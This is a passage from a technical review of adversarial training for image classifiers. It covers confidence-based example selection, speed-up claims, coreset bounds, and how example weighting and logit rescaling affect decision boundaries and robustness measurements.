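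Ranking examples by confidence is safer than relying on the confidence values themselves, but with more than two classes, rescaling the logits can also change the ranking. Logits of 2, 1.5 and −10 give a top probability of 0.62, while logits of 2, 1 and 1 give 0.58. Multiplying all the logits by 10 reverses the order, because the top probabilities become 0.993 and 0.9999. The logit margins, 0.5 and 1, keep their order at any scale, which is a reason to prefer them for ranking.

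Probabilities also barely change far from the boundary. With two classes, logit margins of 8 and 16 give probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.9999999. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes this saturation and instead treats the largest logit as proportional to distance. This can only be a rough rule, because adding the same number to every logit raises the largest one without moving the boundary. Saturation matters little for finding the least confident examples, but it makes the differences among the most confident ones hard to use.

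### Clean inputs, attacked inputs and separate networks

A score from the clean input takes one forward pass and is available before the program decides whether to attack. But it contains no information about the slope, so both examples with a margin of 4 look equally safe. If an attack achieved the largest change that the constants allow, their margins would fall to 2.4 and −2.3, and a score from the attacked inputs would separate them. MAIL normally computes its margins from attacked inputs. The program then has to attack every example first, and the score's accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. If PGD gets stuck, a vulnerable example keeps a wide margin.

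On attacked inputs, the score should also use the correct label. Kalita and Singh tested whether low top probability could distinguish inputs attacked by PGD, with a budget of 2/255, from clean ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.37. This is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the attacked inputs tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. The true-class probability and the margins avoid this problem because they fall when the network assigns high probability to a wrong class.

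As an alternative, Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes, such as a small rotation or blur, and measured how much the prediction and its confidence changed. This score reached 0.83 on the same task. On clean data, however, it was worse than top probability at finding misclassified images, and it took 8 to 15 times the computation for one group of networks. Asante and colleagues' method also selects examples by their stability under such changes. Finding mistakes is a different task from finding examples near the boundary, so these results do not refute Asante and colleagues' method, but they suggest that stability does not always add information beyond confidence.

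Taking confidence scores from a separately trained network creates another difficulty, because that network's boundary is not the one that adversarial training has to move. Losch and colleagues took their entropy scores from an ordinary classifier. Attacks can change nearly all of such a classifier's predictions, so almost every example lies close to its boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues caution that distances may mean little in a network this fragile.

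Scores can also depend on which network produces them. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) scored examples by the size of the loss gradient in a pretrained network, but the scores varied considerably between pretrained networks. Ordering examples by when a network learned them gave different results for different architectures. They rejected both scores. The scores they kept, which included average confidence over many networks, were broadly consistent across architectures and training settings. Losch and colleagues' averaging over saved versions may provide some of this stability, though all their versions came from one training run.

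### Early scores and outdated scores

A confidence score from the start of training reflects a decision boundary that will soon move a long way. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance from pictures to the boundary epoch by epoch on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They estimated each distance with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and takes the smallest step across the resulting boundary. The pictures lay very close to the boundary before training, but their average distance from it jumped after one epoch.

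In ordinary training, the average distance to the decision boundary later shrank while accuracy kept rising. Adversarial training greatly reduced this decline. Since ordinary training also tends to raise the probability of the correct class, average confidence can grow while average distance falls. Within the same epoch, more confident examples may still be further from the boundary than less confident ones, but a rise in an example's confidence from one epoch to the next is poor evidence that it has moved further from the boundary.

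Early scores are therefore a weak basis for selection, which is why margin sampling and MAIL start using them only later in training. This delay also postpones any benefit from selection.

Stored scores go out of date because the boundary keeps moving after they are computed. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured the direction of this movement for individual examples. They took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% accuracy under PGD-20, and gave each a single update on a batch attacked with 10-step PGD. Among correctly classified examples within 8/255 of the boundary, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second. These examples became more vulnerable even though the networks had just trained on attacks against them.

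With batches of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10 contains about 390 updates, so a score from the previous epoch may already be wrong. Xu and colleagues reported only relative speeds, so their results don't show how quickly the ranking of examples changes. BulletTrain and margin sampling largely avoid outdated scores by scoring each batch just before they use it. A ranking fixed before adversarial training is the most likely to be outdated.

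Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, use a compromise. Their "robustness confidence" is a moving average of the true-class probability on the attacked input x′:

$$c^{t}=\alpha\,c^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_y(x')$$

Here t is the epoch, and α determines how much weight past epochs get. Averaging smooths out chance variation but makes the score slow to respond. Suppose α is 0.9 and an example's probability rises from a steady 0.2 to a steady 0.8. Its score is only 0.45 after five epochs and 0.59 after ten. Ge and colleagues also train for a few warm-up epochs before using the score to adjust how strongly each example contributes to robustness.

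### How well scores agree with the outcomes of attacks

Hua and colleagues averaged BulletTrain's score, the signed prediction variance, within each of their three groups. As they expected, outliers usually scored lowest, followed by boundary examples and then robust examples. The outliers' low scores are not evidence that the score measures distance to the boundary, because it is negative by definition whenever the network misclassifies the clean input. The informative comparison is between boundary and robust examples, whose averages differed in the expected direction, although individual scores overlapped. These two groups are separated only by whether an attack succeeded within the budget, so the comparison treats an example almost on the boundary the same as one whose distance is just within the budget.

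Ge and colleagues reported that, across individual training examples, robustness confidence correlates with both learning stability (how steadily a network learns an example) and GAIRAT's count of the attack steps needed to change the prediction. They also reported that low-confidence examples generally need fewer steps. They presented the correlations as scatter plots without coefficients, so the strength of the correlations is uncertain.

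This agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because robustness confidence and the step count both depend on how an example fares under PGD, so PGD's errors can affect both. The step count also depends on the attack's path, so it is not a distance. Carlini and colleagues preferred to measure the size of the smallest perturbation they could find, which they considered generally more accurate, although it took 10 to 100 times as long on average. The results from BulletTrain and from Ge and colleagues therefore support using confidence to sort examples coarsely, but they do not establish that it measures distance.

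### Testing confidence against measured distances

The most direct evidence comes from Ngnawé and colleagues, who studied 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. For each network, they used the FAB attack without a perturbation limit to estimate the distance from all 10,000 test images to the decision boundary. They compared these distances with logit margins, the differences between the two largest logits. To check the estimates, they calculated the percentage of test images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary. This percentage differed from accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 points on CIFAR-100.

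They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 on CIFAR-100 and, with two exceptions, from 0.68 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table is based on a margin threshold high enough to catch 95% of the images that are vulnerable at 8/255. It shows the share of robust images that this threshold would wrongly flag as vulnerable.

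| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin adversarial training | 0.28 | 64% | 83% |
| DyART | 0.43 | 72% | 83% |
| MART | 0.68 | 84% | 30% |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 0.74 | 87% | 31% |
| Plain adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 0.75 | 88% | 23% |

For most of these networks, the logit margin is good enough to sort examples roughly. With the plain network, a program using the margin could find nearly all the vulnerable images and still skip the attack on about three quarters of the robust ones. With the two exceptions, it could skip the attack on fewer than one in five robust images.

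The exceptions, DyART and max-margin training, treat examples unequally, as does MART, which has the next lowest τ. Xu and colleagues designed DyART to increase the smallest distances first, and max-margin training sets a separate budget for each example. Three networks are too few to establish a cause, but training that depends on an example's vulnerability may weaken the link between margin and distance. If so, selecting by confidence could gradually make confidence a worse guide to distance. This remains a conjecture because the table includes neither BulletTrain nor margin sampling.

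Ngnawé and colleagues partly corrected the two exceptions by training a small additional network to predict distance from the internal features, using 5,000 training images with measured distances. Replacing the logit margin with its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one exception and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The internal features therefore contained useful information about distance that the logit margin did not capture well.

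A good overall correlation can also hide errors in particular classes. The digit 1 stood out when Carlini and colleagues compared average confidence with distance on MNIST. Networks classified it with very high confidence, but small perturbations could change the prediction. A training method that skipped confident examples would therefore skip many of these 1s.

Researchers can settle the question for a given model by repeating Ngnawé and colleagues' comparison during training, on the training images the program selects from. At several epochs, they would freeze the network, estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for each image in a random sample, and compare the resulting ranking with the confidence ranking. Misclassified images need a separate comparison. Mickisch and colleagues found that these images lay closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified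 ones, but a signed score puts the most confident mistakes at the far end of the ranking.

The attack must run long enough for the distances to be reliable. Xu and colleagues found good estimates for about 85% of correctly classified images with 100 iterations of FAB, but with 20 iterations hardly any met all their checks. Each iteration needs one backward pass per class, so 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about a million backward passes, a little less than two epochs of ten-step adversarial training. That is too much computation for routine selection but practical for an occasional check. The measured distances could also be used to compare scores from clean inputs, attacked inputs and earlier epochs.

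## Whether selection speeds up convergence or only makes each epoch cheaper

Even a perfect ranking of examples would shorten training only if ranking them took less time than the attacks it avoided and the network did not then need many extra epochs. Researchers who call a selection method faster do not always measure both the time saved per epoch and the number of epochs needed.

### Three meanings of "faster"

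Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, treat running time as the product of three numbers: network passes per example, examples per epoch, and epochs. To compare methods, it helps to fix a target. The time a network takes to reach a robust accuracy a is

$$\text{time}(a)=E(a)\times C\times\tau$$

E(a) is the number of epochs the network needs to reach a, and C is the number of pairs of forward and backward passes in each epoch. τ is the total running time divided by the number of pairs, so it includes overhead such as scoring.

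A claimed speedup can refer to the computation per epoch, C, the number of epochs needed, E(a), or their product. Only a smaller product produces a robust network sooner. Suppose selection divides C by 3, but the network needs 50% more epochs, and small batches use the hardware less efficiently, which raises the time per unit of computation, τ, by 30%. Training is then 3/(1.5 × 1.3), or about 1.5, times as fast.

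Counting epochs can also mislead when a method removes examples, because its epochs contain fewer weight updates. A network trained for 100 epochs on 30% of the data gets as many updates as one trained for 30 epochs on all of it.

### The limit on cheaper epochs

Suppose the program attacks a share ρ of the examples with N steps and uses every example, attacked or clean, in one weight update. BulletTrain's speed-up formula, which compares the passes needed with and without selection, then simplifies to this ceiling per epoch:

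$$\frac{N+1}{\rho N+1}$$

Attacking only a quarter of the examples can make each epoch at most 11/3.5, or about 3.1, times as fast with a ten-step attack, and 2/1.25, or 1.6, times as fast with a single-step attack. Even training with no attack could run only twice as fast as full single-step training, so selection can save little when the attack already takes little compute.

A program that drops the unselected examples also skips their weight updates. If it keeps a fraction ρ of the examples and uses N attack steps, its compute per original example is ρ(N + 1), so it can speed up each epoch by at most a factor of 1/ρ, whatever the value of N.

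| Attack steps | Half attacked, rest clean | Quarter attacked, rest clean | Half kept, rest removed | Quarter kept, rest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2 | 4 |

These ceilings leave out the time spent on scoring. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a forward-backward pair, scoring every clean input lowers the ceiling when a quarter of the examples are selected from 3.1 to 2.9 with ten attack steps, and from 1.6 to 1.3 with one. Asante and colleagues' stability score takes two forward passes because it compares the outputs for an image and an altered copy. With a single-step attack, that would lower the ceiling to 1.04 unless the program reused one of the passes for training.

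Hardware also limits how much time selection saves. Attack steps run one after another, so attacking 32 of 128 examples still takes ten steps. If 32 examples do not fill the graphics processor, each step takes more than a quarter of the time it would take for all 128. This may partly explain why margin sampling saved much less time than expected from its number of passes.

Some methods also have to train a network first to score the examples. In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023) timed a method that ranks images by how steadily a network learns them and then removes half. It took 39,971 seconds including the preliminary training, compared with 20,200 seconds for training without selection.

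### What the timed experiments saved

The method that Mendonça and colleagues propose selects by loss, after the attack:

1. Attack every picture in the batch and put the clean and attacked copies together.
2. Run all the copies forward and compute the cross-entropy loss of each.
3. Keep the half with the highest loss.
4. Run the backward pass and update the weights on that half only.

A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with a 20-step attack. For each picture, the attack takes 40 passes and training on the two copies takes another four. Selection removes one of those four, so it should save about 2% of the 44 passes. The measured time for 200 epochs also fell by about 2%, from 20,200 seconds to 19,771.

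A second version starts with all the copies and keeps fewer as accuracy rises. It took 20,161 seconds for 200 epochs, and Mendonça and colleagues note that stopping at epoch 150 would reduce this to 15,261. But the baseline, which does not select examples, would take about 15,150 seconds if stopped at the same epoch. They argue that the second version converges sooner because it uses more examples at the start, but they give accuracy curves rather than the number of epochs each method needed to reach a target. Selection by loss beat a random mix of clean and attacked copies, mainly in clean accuracy.

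The speed-ups of 2 to 3.5 times in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* also depend little on which examples the program selects. The program changes each pixel value at random by up to 60 on a 0–255 scale, or draws a few grid lines across the picture, and marks the example as attack-prone if the predicted class changes. It repeats this every four epochs and typically marks 30% to 40% of the data. Only every third weight update then uses an attacked batch from this subset, and the rest use clean batches.

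An attacked batch takes the same time whether its images come from the selected subset or the whole dataset. The time saved per update comes from the clean batches, and attacking random images at every third update would save just as much. With a single-step attack, three adversarial updates take six forward-backward passes per example, while one adversarial and two clean updates take four, so the expected speed-up is 1.5. The measured speed-ups were 3.52 on MNIST and 1.98 on CIFAR-10, so something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the number of updates or attack steps. On ImageNet, where the baseline was the faster method of Shafahi and colleagues, the speed-up was 1.20. Robust accuracy rose by 1.0 point on MNIST and fell by 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. The experiments did not include an AutoAttack test, and without a comparison with a random subset, they don't show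 whether selecting examples by confidence helped.

Removing examples shortens an epoch more predictably, but it usually lowers accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 30 networks per setting with a single-step attack and removed part of the data once, early in training. On CIFAR-10, removing a random 60% cut training time from 30.2 minutes to 16.0, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.6% to 33.5%. Removing equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples instead took slightly longer than random removal, at 16.6 minutes, and reduced accuracy further, to 25.3%.

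Adv-GLISTER, one of the methods Li, Zhao and colleagues use in *Less is More*, chooses a new training subset every 20 epochs. It picks the subset that should give the lowest adversarial loss on held-out images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, keeping 30% of the data, and also combined their method with BulletTrain.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Speed-up per epoch |
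|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.06% | 1 |
| TRADES with BulletTrain | 47.93% | 2.16 |
| TRADES with 30% of the data | 41.61% | 3.45 |
| TRADES with 30% of the data and BulletTrain | 40.77% | 5.66 |
| MART | 46.94% | 1 |
| MART with BulletTrain | 43.77% | 1.65 |
| MART with 30% of the data | 39.86% | 3.44 |
| MART with 30% of the data and BulletTrain | 38.99% | 5.12 |

The speed-ups of 3.44 and 3.45 are slightly above 1/0.3, probably because the method also sets aside a tenth of the training data for validation. These are speed-ups per epoch, and the networks lost about seven points of robust accuracy. Longer training did not make up for this loss. After 200 epochs with TRADES, the network trained on 30% of the data reached 42.43%, less than a point above its accuracy after 100 epochs. At the reported times per epoch, those 200 epochs took about 6.7 hours, compared with 11.6 hours for 100 epochs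 on all the data. Training on the subset takes less time, but E(a) has no value for a target such as 45% within the training lengths that Li and colleagues tested.

Their table also includes AutoAttack results, which the original BulletTrain paper lacks. With TRADES, BulletTrain lost 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and gained 0.5 on CIFAR-100. With MART, it lost 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. BulletTrain's robustness is therefore mostly real, at least with TRADES, but the gain over MART that Hua and colleagues found under PGD did not appear under AutoAttack.

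### Time to a set accuracy

In *Case-Aware Adversarial Training*, Fan, Liu and Chen (2022) measured how long training took to reach fixed levels of accuracy. Their program attacks every example in a batch, so each batch takes as much computation as in plain adversarial training. It saves time only if its choice of examples lets the network reach those levels in fewer updates.

The score estimates how much the network could gain from an example:

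$$w=\max_{k\ne y}\ln p_k(x')-\ln p_y(x')$$

The score w equals the logit margin on the attacked input x′ with its sign reversed, because the softmax denominator cancels. If the attack leaves the true class with probability 0.2 and the strongest wrong class with 0.7, w is 1.25. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, w is −0.22. The program averages each new score with the old one and draws examples with higher scores more often. It takes equal numbers from each class and never repeats an example within a batch. Fan and colleagues do not explain how they turn negative scores into sampling probabilities.

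The scores come from attacks that training has already run, so they need no extra passes. But the program updates a score only when it draws the example, so an example that once looked easy may keep an outdated low score for a long time.

The table gives training times for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy under PGD-20 with ten restarts.

| Dataset and target | Plain | Weighted sampling | Speed-up |
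|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 0.85 hours | 0.67 hours | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 55% | 2.09 hours | 1.33 hours | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 7.50 hours | 2.37 hours | 3.2 |
| MNIST, 60% | 179.2 seconds | 167.7 seconds | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 90% | 1,075.2 seconds | 941.8 seconds | 1.1 |

The MNIST times are whole multiples of 12.8 seconds for plain training and, within rounding, of 12.9 seconds for weighted sampling, which are presumably the times per iteration. If so, plain training reached 90% after 84 iterations and weighted sampling after 73, so the whole gain came from needing fewer iterations.

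The threefold speed-up on CIFAR-10 is less certain than it seems. Accuracy rises slowly near the end of training, so a small difference in accuracy can become a large difference in the time needed to reach a threshold. At the 50% target, weighted sampling was only 1.3 times faster. Fan and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget, which may have been smaller than 8/255, since 60% is about ten points above what Wang and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-18 at that budget. They also did not use AutoAttack or test class balancing separately. Plain training draws its batches at random, so it is a random control only for the score and the balancing together.

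### Coresets and their convergence bound

A coreset is a small weighted subset that stands in for a full dataset. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, choose one by its effect on the weight update instead of by confidence. They look for a subset S and weights γ that keep this error small:

$$\Gamma=\Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i')-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta \ell(x_j')\Big\|$$

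V is the full training set, and each x′ is an attacked input. If Γ is zero, updating on the subset changes the network's weights exactly as updating on all the data would.

Their theorem limits how far training on such subsets can end up from the best possible result. Let L(θ) be the total adversarial loss on the full dataset, θ* the best weights and Γ_t the error at update t. After T updates,

$$\min_{t<T}L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\le\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t$$

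The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the network's weights, that it changes by at most σ per unit change in them, and that the weights stay within a distance Δ of the best ones. It also assumes gradient descent with a constant learning rate of Δ/(σ√T). Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The second term is Δ times the average error, so longer training shrinks it only if the subsets get better. If the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), the first term shrinks in proportion to 1/T and errors late in training have more weight.

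The theorem assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, so for them it is only a motivation. Even where it applies, it does not imply faster convergence, because a perfect coreset removes the second term and leaves the bound for training on all the data. The theorem therefore supports using less compute per epoch without needing many more epochs, but it gives no reason to expect fewer.

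A confidence rule does not guarantee the same bound, because it does nothing to keep Γ small. Suppose a network has two parameters, and four attacked examples have the gradients (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2). The full gradient is (2, 4). If the last two examples have the lowest confidence, a rule that picks the two least confident examples selects only gradients whose first component is 0. No weighting of those examples can reproduce the first component of the full gradient, so Γ is at least 2. A coreset with one example of each kind, each given a weight of 2, reproduces the full gradient exactly.

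The example may also help explain why gradient alignment, the other rule that Ye and colleagues tried, barely beat random selection. The gradient (0, 2) is closer in direction to (2, 4) than (1, 0) is, so gradient alignment would also pick the last two examples.

A confidence rule can still have a small error in the gradient. Cross-entropy gives small gradients to examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently under attack, so leaving them out may hardly change the total gradient. But checking this requires computing the full gradient, which means attacking every example.

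Coreset selection has to pay this price too, so the program does it only occasionally:

1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period.
2. Attack every training example and compute its gradient for the last layer only.
3. Build the coreset greedily, since finding the best one exactly is computationally intractable.
4. Train adversarially on the coreset for several epochs, then return to the second step.

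For the third step, Dolatabadi and colleagues use two existing algorithms. CRAIG picks representatives so that every example's gradient is similar to that of one representative, and weights each one by the number of examples it represents. GRAD-MATCH repeatedly adds the example that best accounts for the remaining error and recalculates the weights. To save more time, both choose whole batches instead of single examples.

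Using GRAD-MATCH to select half of CIFAR-10 cut the training time of a ResNet-18 from 292.9 to 148.0 minutes, and robust accuracy rose from 41.4% to 45.2%. For a WideResNet-28-10, the time fell from 2,713 to 1,364 minutes and robust accuracy fell from 45.5% to 42.2%. The accuracy tests used attacks similar to those in training. The number of epochs was the same, and both speed-ups were almost exactly 2, the most that removing half of the data could give, so the time saved came from shorter epochs.

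Dolatabadi and colleagues also compared removing the unselected half of the data with keeping it as clean, unattacked examples. Keeping it lengthened training with GRAD-MATCH by only five minutes and raised clean accuracy from 80.7% to 84.3%, but it lowered robust accuracy from 45.2% to 40.1%. Removal also saved time in single-step adversarial training, where using half of the data cut the time from 31.1 to 16.4 minutes. That is a speed-up of 1.9, whereas leaving half unattacked could have given at most 1.3. Robust accuracy stayed at about 48%, although clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

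Dolatabadi and colleagues trained 1.8 times faster than with all the data, even when they renewed the coreset at every epoch. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, because attacking the whole dataset in every epoch would have cancelled the saving if the selection step used the same attack as training. They presumably used a faster attack for selection or took some other shortcut.

In a comparison using TRADES, GRAD-MATCH had lower robust error than random subsets at every subset size. Li and colleagues' AutoAttack results are less favourable. Training with TRADES on 30% of CIFAR-10, selected by their version of GRAD-MATCH, gave 42.2% robust accuracy, almost seven points below training on all the data.

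### Selection with millions of pictures

Scoring becomes a bigger obstacle when people train on a large dataset only once. In *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025) found that in ordinary training on ImageNet and Places365, scoring all the data and then training on the selected part took longer than training on everything. They instead score a small random sample and estimate each remaining image's score from the most similar images in the sample. The score is dynamic uncertainty, which measures how much the probability the model assigns to the true class varies over ten successive epochs, averaged over training.

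Schmidt and colleagues then used the scores for adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When they removed a quarter of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 47.95% with random removal, 50.39% with removal by estimated scores and 52.26% with removal by full scores. In a larger test, they took scores from an ordinary training run on CIFAR-10, extended them to 2 million synthetic images and removed half of these images. Robust accuracy was 63.56%, compared with 63.13% for random removal, while clean accuracy was 0.36 points lower. They do not name the attack where they report these figures.

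Estimating the scores added less than 6% to the computation, so training should be nearly twice as fast as on all 2 million pictures. But removing pictures at random saves as much time and requires no scores. At this scale, selecting by score instead of at random raised robust accuracy by less than half a point and saved no additional time. Schmidt and colleagues thought full adversarial training on all the pictures would take too much computation, so the accuracy lost by removing half of them is unknown. The 2026 experiments of Asante and colleagues used no dataset larger than Tiny-ImageNet, and all the speed results above come from image classifiers.

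### A fair comparison

A fair test would give every method the same total time on the same hardware, including scoring and preliminary training, and fit each learning-rate schedule to that time. The results of Dolatabadi and colleagues show how much the schedule matters. When they halved the number of epochs for the WideResNet, training on all the data took 1,024 minutes and reached 48.9% robust accuracy. The GRAD-MATCH coreset on the original schedule took 1,364 minutes and reached only 42.2%. On the halved schedule, the coreset kept its accuracy and took 523 minutes. They did not try the obvious comparison, which would be training on all the data with the schedule halved again.

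The test also needs a baseline that trains on a random subset of the same size, treated the same way. Random selection needs no scoring, so in an equal-time comparison the time saved should go to extra updates. Another baseline should attack every example with fewer steps. Attacking a share ρ of the data with N steps takes as many attack passes as attacking all of it with ρN steps, so ten steps on a quarter of the data should be compared with two or three steps on all of it. Hua and colleagues made such a comparison for BulletTrain, and BulletTrain was more robust under PGD-20.

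The robust accuracies should come from AutoAttack. With MART on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that BulletTrain lost 2.0 points under PGD-50 but 3.2 under AutoAttack, so PGD alone would have understated the loss of robust accuracy that came with the speed-up.

The table shows which of these checks the speed studies included.

| Study | What it timed | Random control | AutoAttack | Time to a set accuracy |
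|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendonça and colleagues | Whole run | Yes | No | No |
| *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* | Whole run | No | No | No |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Whole run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | One epoch | No | Yes | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Time to target | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Whole run | Yes, with TRADES | No | No |

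Only Fan and colleagues directly measured whether selection lets a network reach a given robustness sooner. Repeating their experiment with a stated budget would require saving each network at regular intervals and running AutoAttack on a fixed sample of test images. Plotting the results against both epochs and minutes would distinguish faster learning per epoch from shorter epochs.

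## Whether selection shifts the decision boundary

A method that shortens training may also produce a different network. Giving some examples more weight should move the decision boundary away from them, and may move it closer to the examples that lost weight. This depends partly on whether the method uses the correct label to set the weights.

### How a weight changes the best prediction

The following derivation is not a published result, but it needs only the definition of cross-entropy. Suppose a network has enough capacity to choose its output freely at every input. At an input x, class k is the correct label with probability η_k, which is below 1 if the picture is ambiguous or some labels are wrong. Let w_k be the weight that the program gives to an example at x with label k. The average weighted loss at x, and the probabilities that minimise it, are

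$$-\sum_k \eta_k w_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k=\frac{\eta_k w_k}{\sum_j \eta_j w_j}$$

The best prediction is therefore the class with the largest η_k·w_k. Kanai and colleagues state the same rule for weights fixed in advance for each class.

If the weight depends only on the input, as entropy does, it is the same for every label at x, so it cancels and leaves p_k = η_k. Weighting by entropy can therefore change how quickly the network learns an input, but not what it should eventually predict there. The label still affects the weight indirectly, because the attack uses the label to choose the perturbed input.

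Margins and misclassification depend on the label. Suppose A is the correct label for 70% of the examples at x and B for the other 30%. If the network predicts A, it misclassifies every example labelled B. If training gives misclassified examples three times the weight of the others, A has a total weight of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and B has 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The best prediction under these weights becomes B, which is wrong 70% of the time.

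If the program keeps recomputing the example weights, the prediction does not settle on B. Once the network predicts B, the examples labelled A are misclassified, and their weight is 2.1, against 0.3 for those labelled B. This pushes the network back towards A until the prediction flips again. The output therefore stays close to equal probabilities for the two classes, which puts x on the decision boundary.

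A smooth rule like MAIL's avoids the flipping. With two classes and β = 0, the network settles where

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{-\gamma m}, \qquad m=p_A-p_B$$

Without weighting, the margin m would be 0.40. With γ = 2 it is 0.21, and with γ = 10 it is 0.07. The network still predicts A, but with much less confidence.

Dropping the misclassified examples has the opposite effect. If the network predicts A, only the examples labelled A remain, and the best probability for A rises to 1. If the network starts by predicting B, only the examples labelled B remain, and no remaining example at this input corrects the mistake. Either way, dropping these examples reinforces the current boundary. BulletTrain avoids this problem because it still trains on the clean versions of misclassified examples.

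CIFAR-10 rarely contains the same picture under two labels, so the effect on clean pictures is probably small. But attacks can create a similar conflict by moving pictures from different classes close together. The derivation shows which way a label-dependent weight pushes the network at such points, but not how common such points are.

### When the network cannot fit everything

When a model has limited capacity, weighting the training examples can move its decision boundary even if the weights don't depend on the label. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line can't fit the whole curve, and the weights influence where its errors fall.

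Changing the weights of training examples can also move a classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a classifier can only place one threshold on a line, predicting A to the left of it and B to the right. The data contain ten examples of A at position 1, six of B at position 2 and five of A at position 3. A threshold between positions 1 and 2 is best because it makes five errors, while one beyond position 3 makes six. If the examples at position 3 are given double weight, the first threshold has a weighted error of ten and the second still has six. The best threshold is now beyond position 3, and the classifier gets the examples at position 2 wrong.

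Adversarial training is closer to the limited-capacity case than to the unlimited one, because networks usually fail to fit all the attacked training images. Entropy weighting could therefore still move the decision boundary, although it has no built-in tendency to favour the less likely label.

### Moved boundaries and misleading gradients

An improvement under PGD does not show that the boundary has moved. PGD can fail because the boundary is far away or because the gradient points in an unhelpful direction. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

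$$\nabla_x \ell=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k and p_k is its probability. When p_y is very close to 1, every term almost vanishes, so very large logits can make PGD fail without moving the boundary. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed an attack that replaces the logits with the cosines of the angles between the network's last features and its class weights, because rescaling the logits does not change these angles.

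Very small logits cause a different problem. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0.2 and three wrong classes have logits of 0.1, 0 and 0. The probabilities are nearly equal, so the strongest wrong class gets only 36% of the weight on the wrong classes. The PGD gradient is spread over all three, although only one of them has to exceed the true class's logit. If the attacker multiplies the logits by ten before computing the gradient, the strongest wrong class's share rises to 58%, and the attack focuses more on that class.

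In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to attack a WideResNet-32-10 that they had retrained on CIFAR-10 with GAIRAT. Of the scaling factors they tried, 10 lowered the network's accuracy most. The table compares their results with the original papers' figures for ordinary attacks. PGD+ uses 40 steps from each of five random starts, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly at all 200 steps.

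| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Rescaling weakened the attack on the networks trained with plain and friendly adversarial training, by more than 20 points for the friendly network. For GAIRAT, it made PGD-20 about ten points stronger. The fairest comparison uses the strongest attack on each network. Accuracy is then 46.08% for plain training and 43.27% for GAIRAT, so GAIRAT is almost three points behind, although it was seven points ahead under PGD-20.

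The scaling factor is used only to create the attacked images, so it cannot move the boundary. The ten points GAIRAT lost came from an error in the original measurement. Running PGD for longer would not have revealed the error, since 200 very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues had not run AutoAttack, so their results did not show how much closer to the images GAIRAT's boundary was.

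### The margins of easy examples

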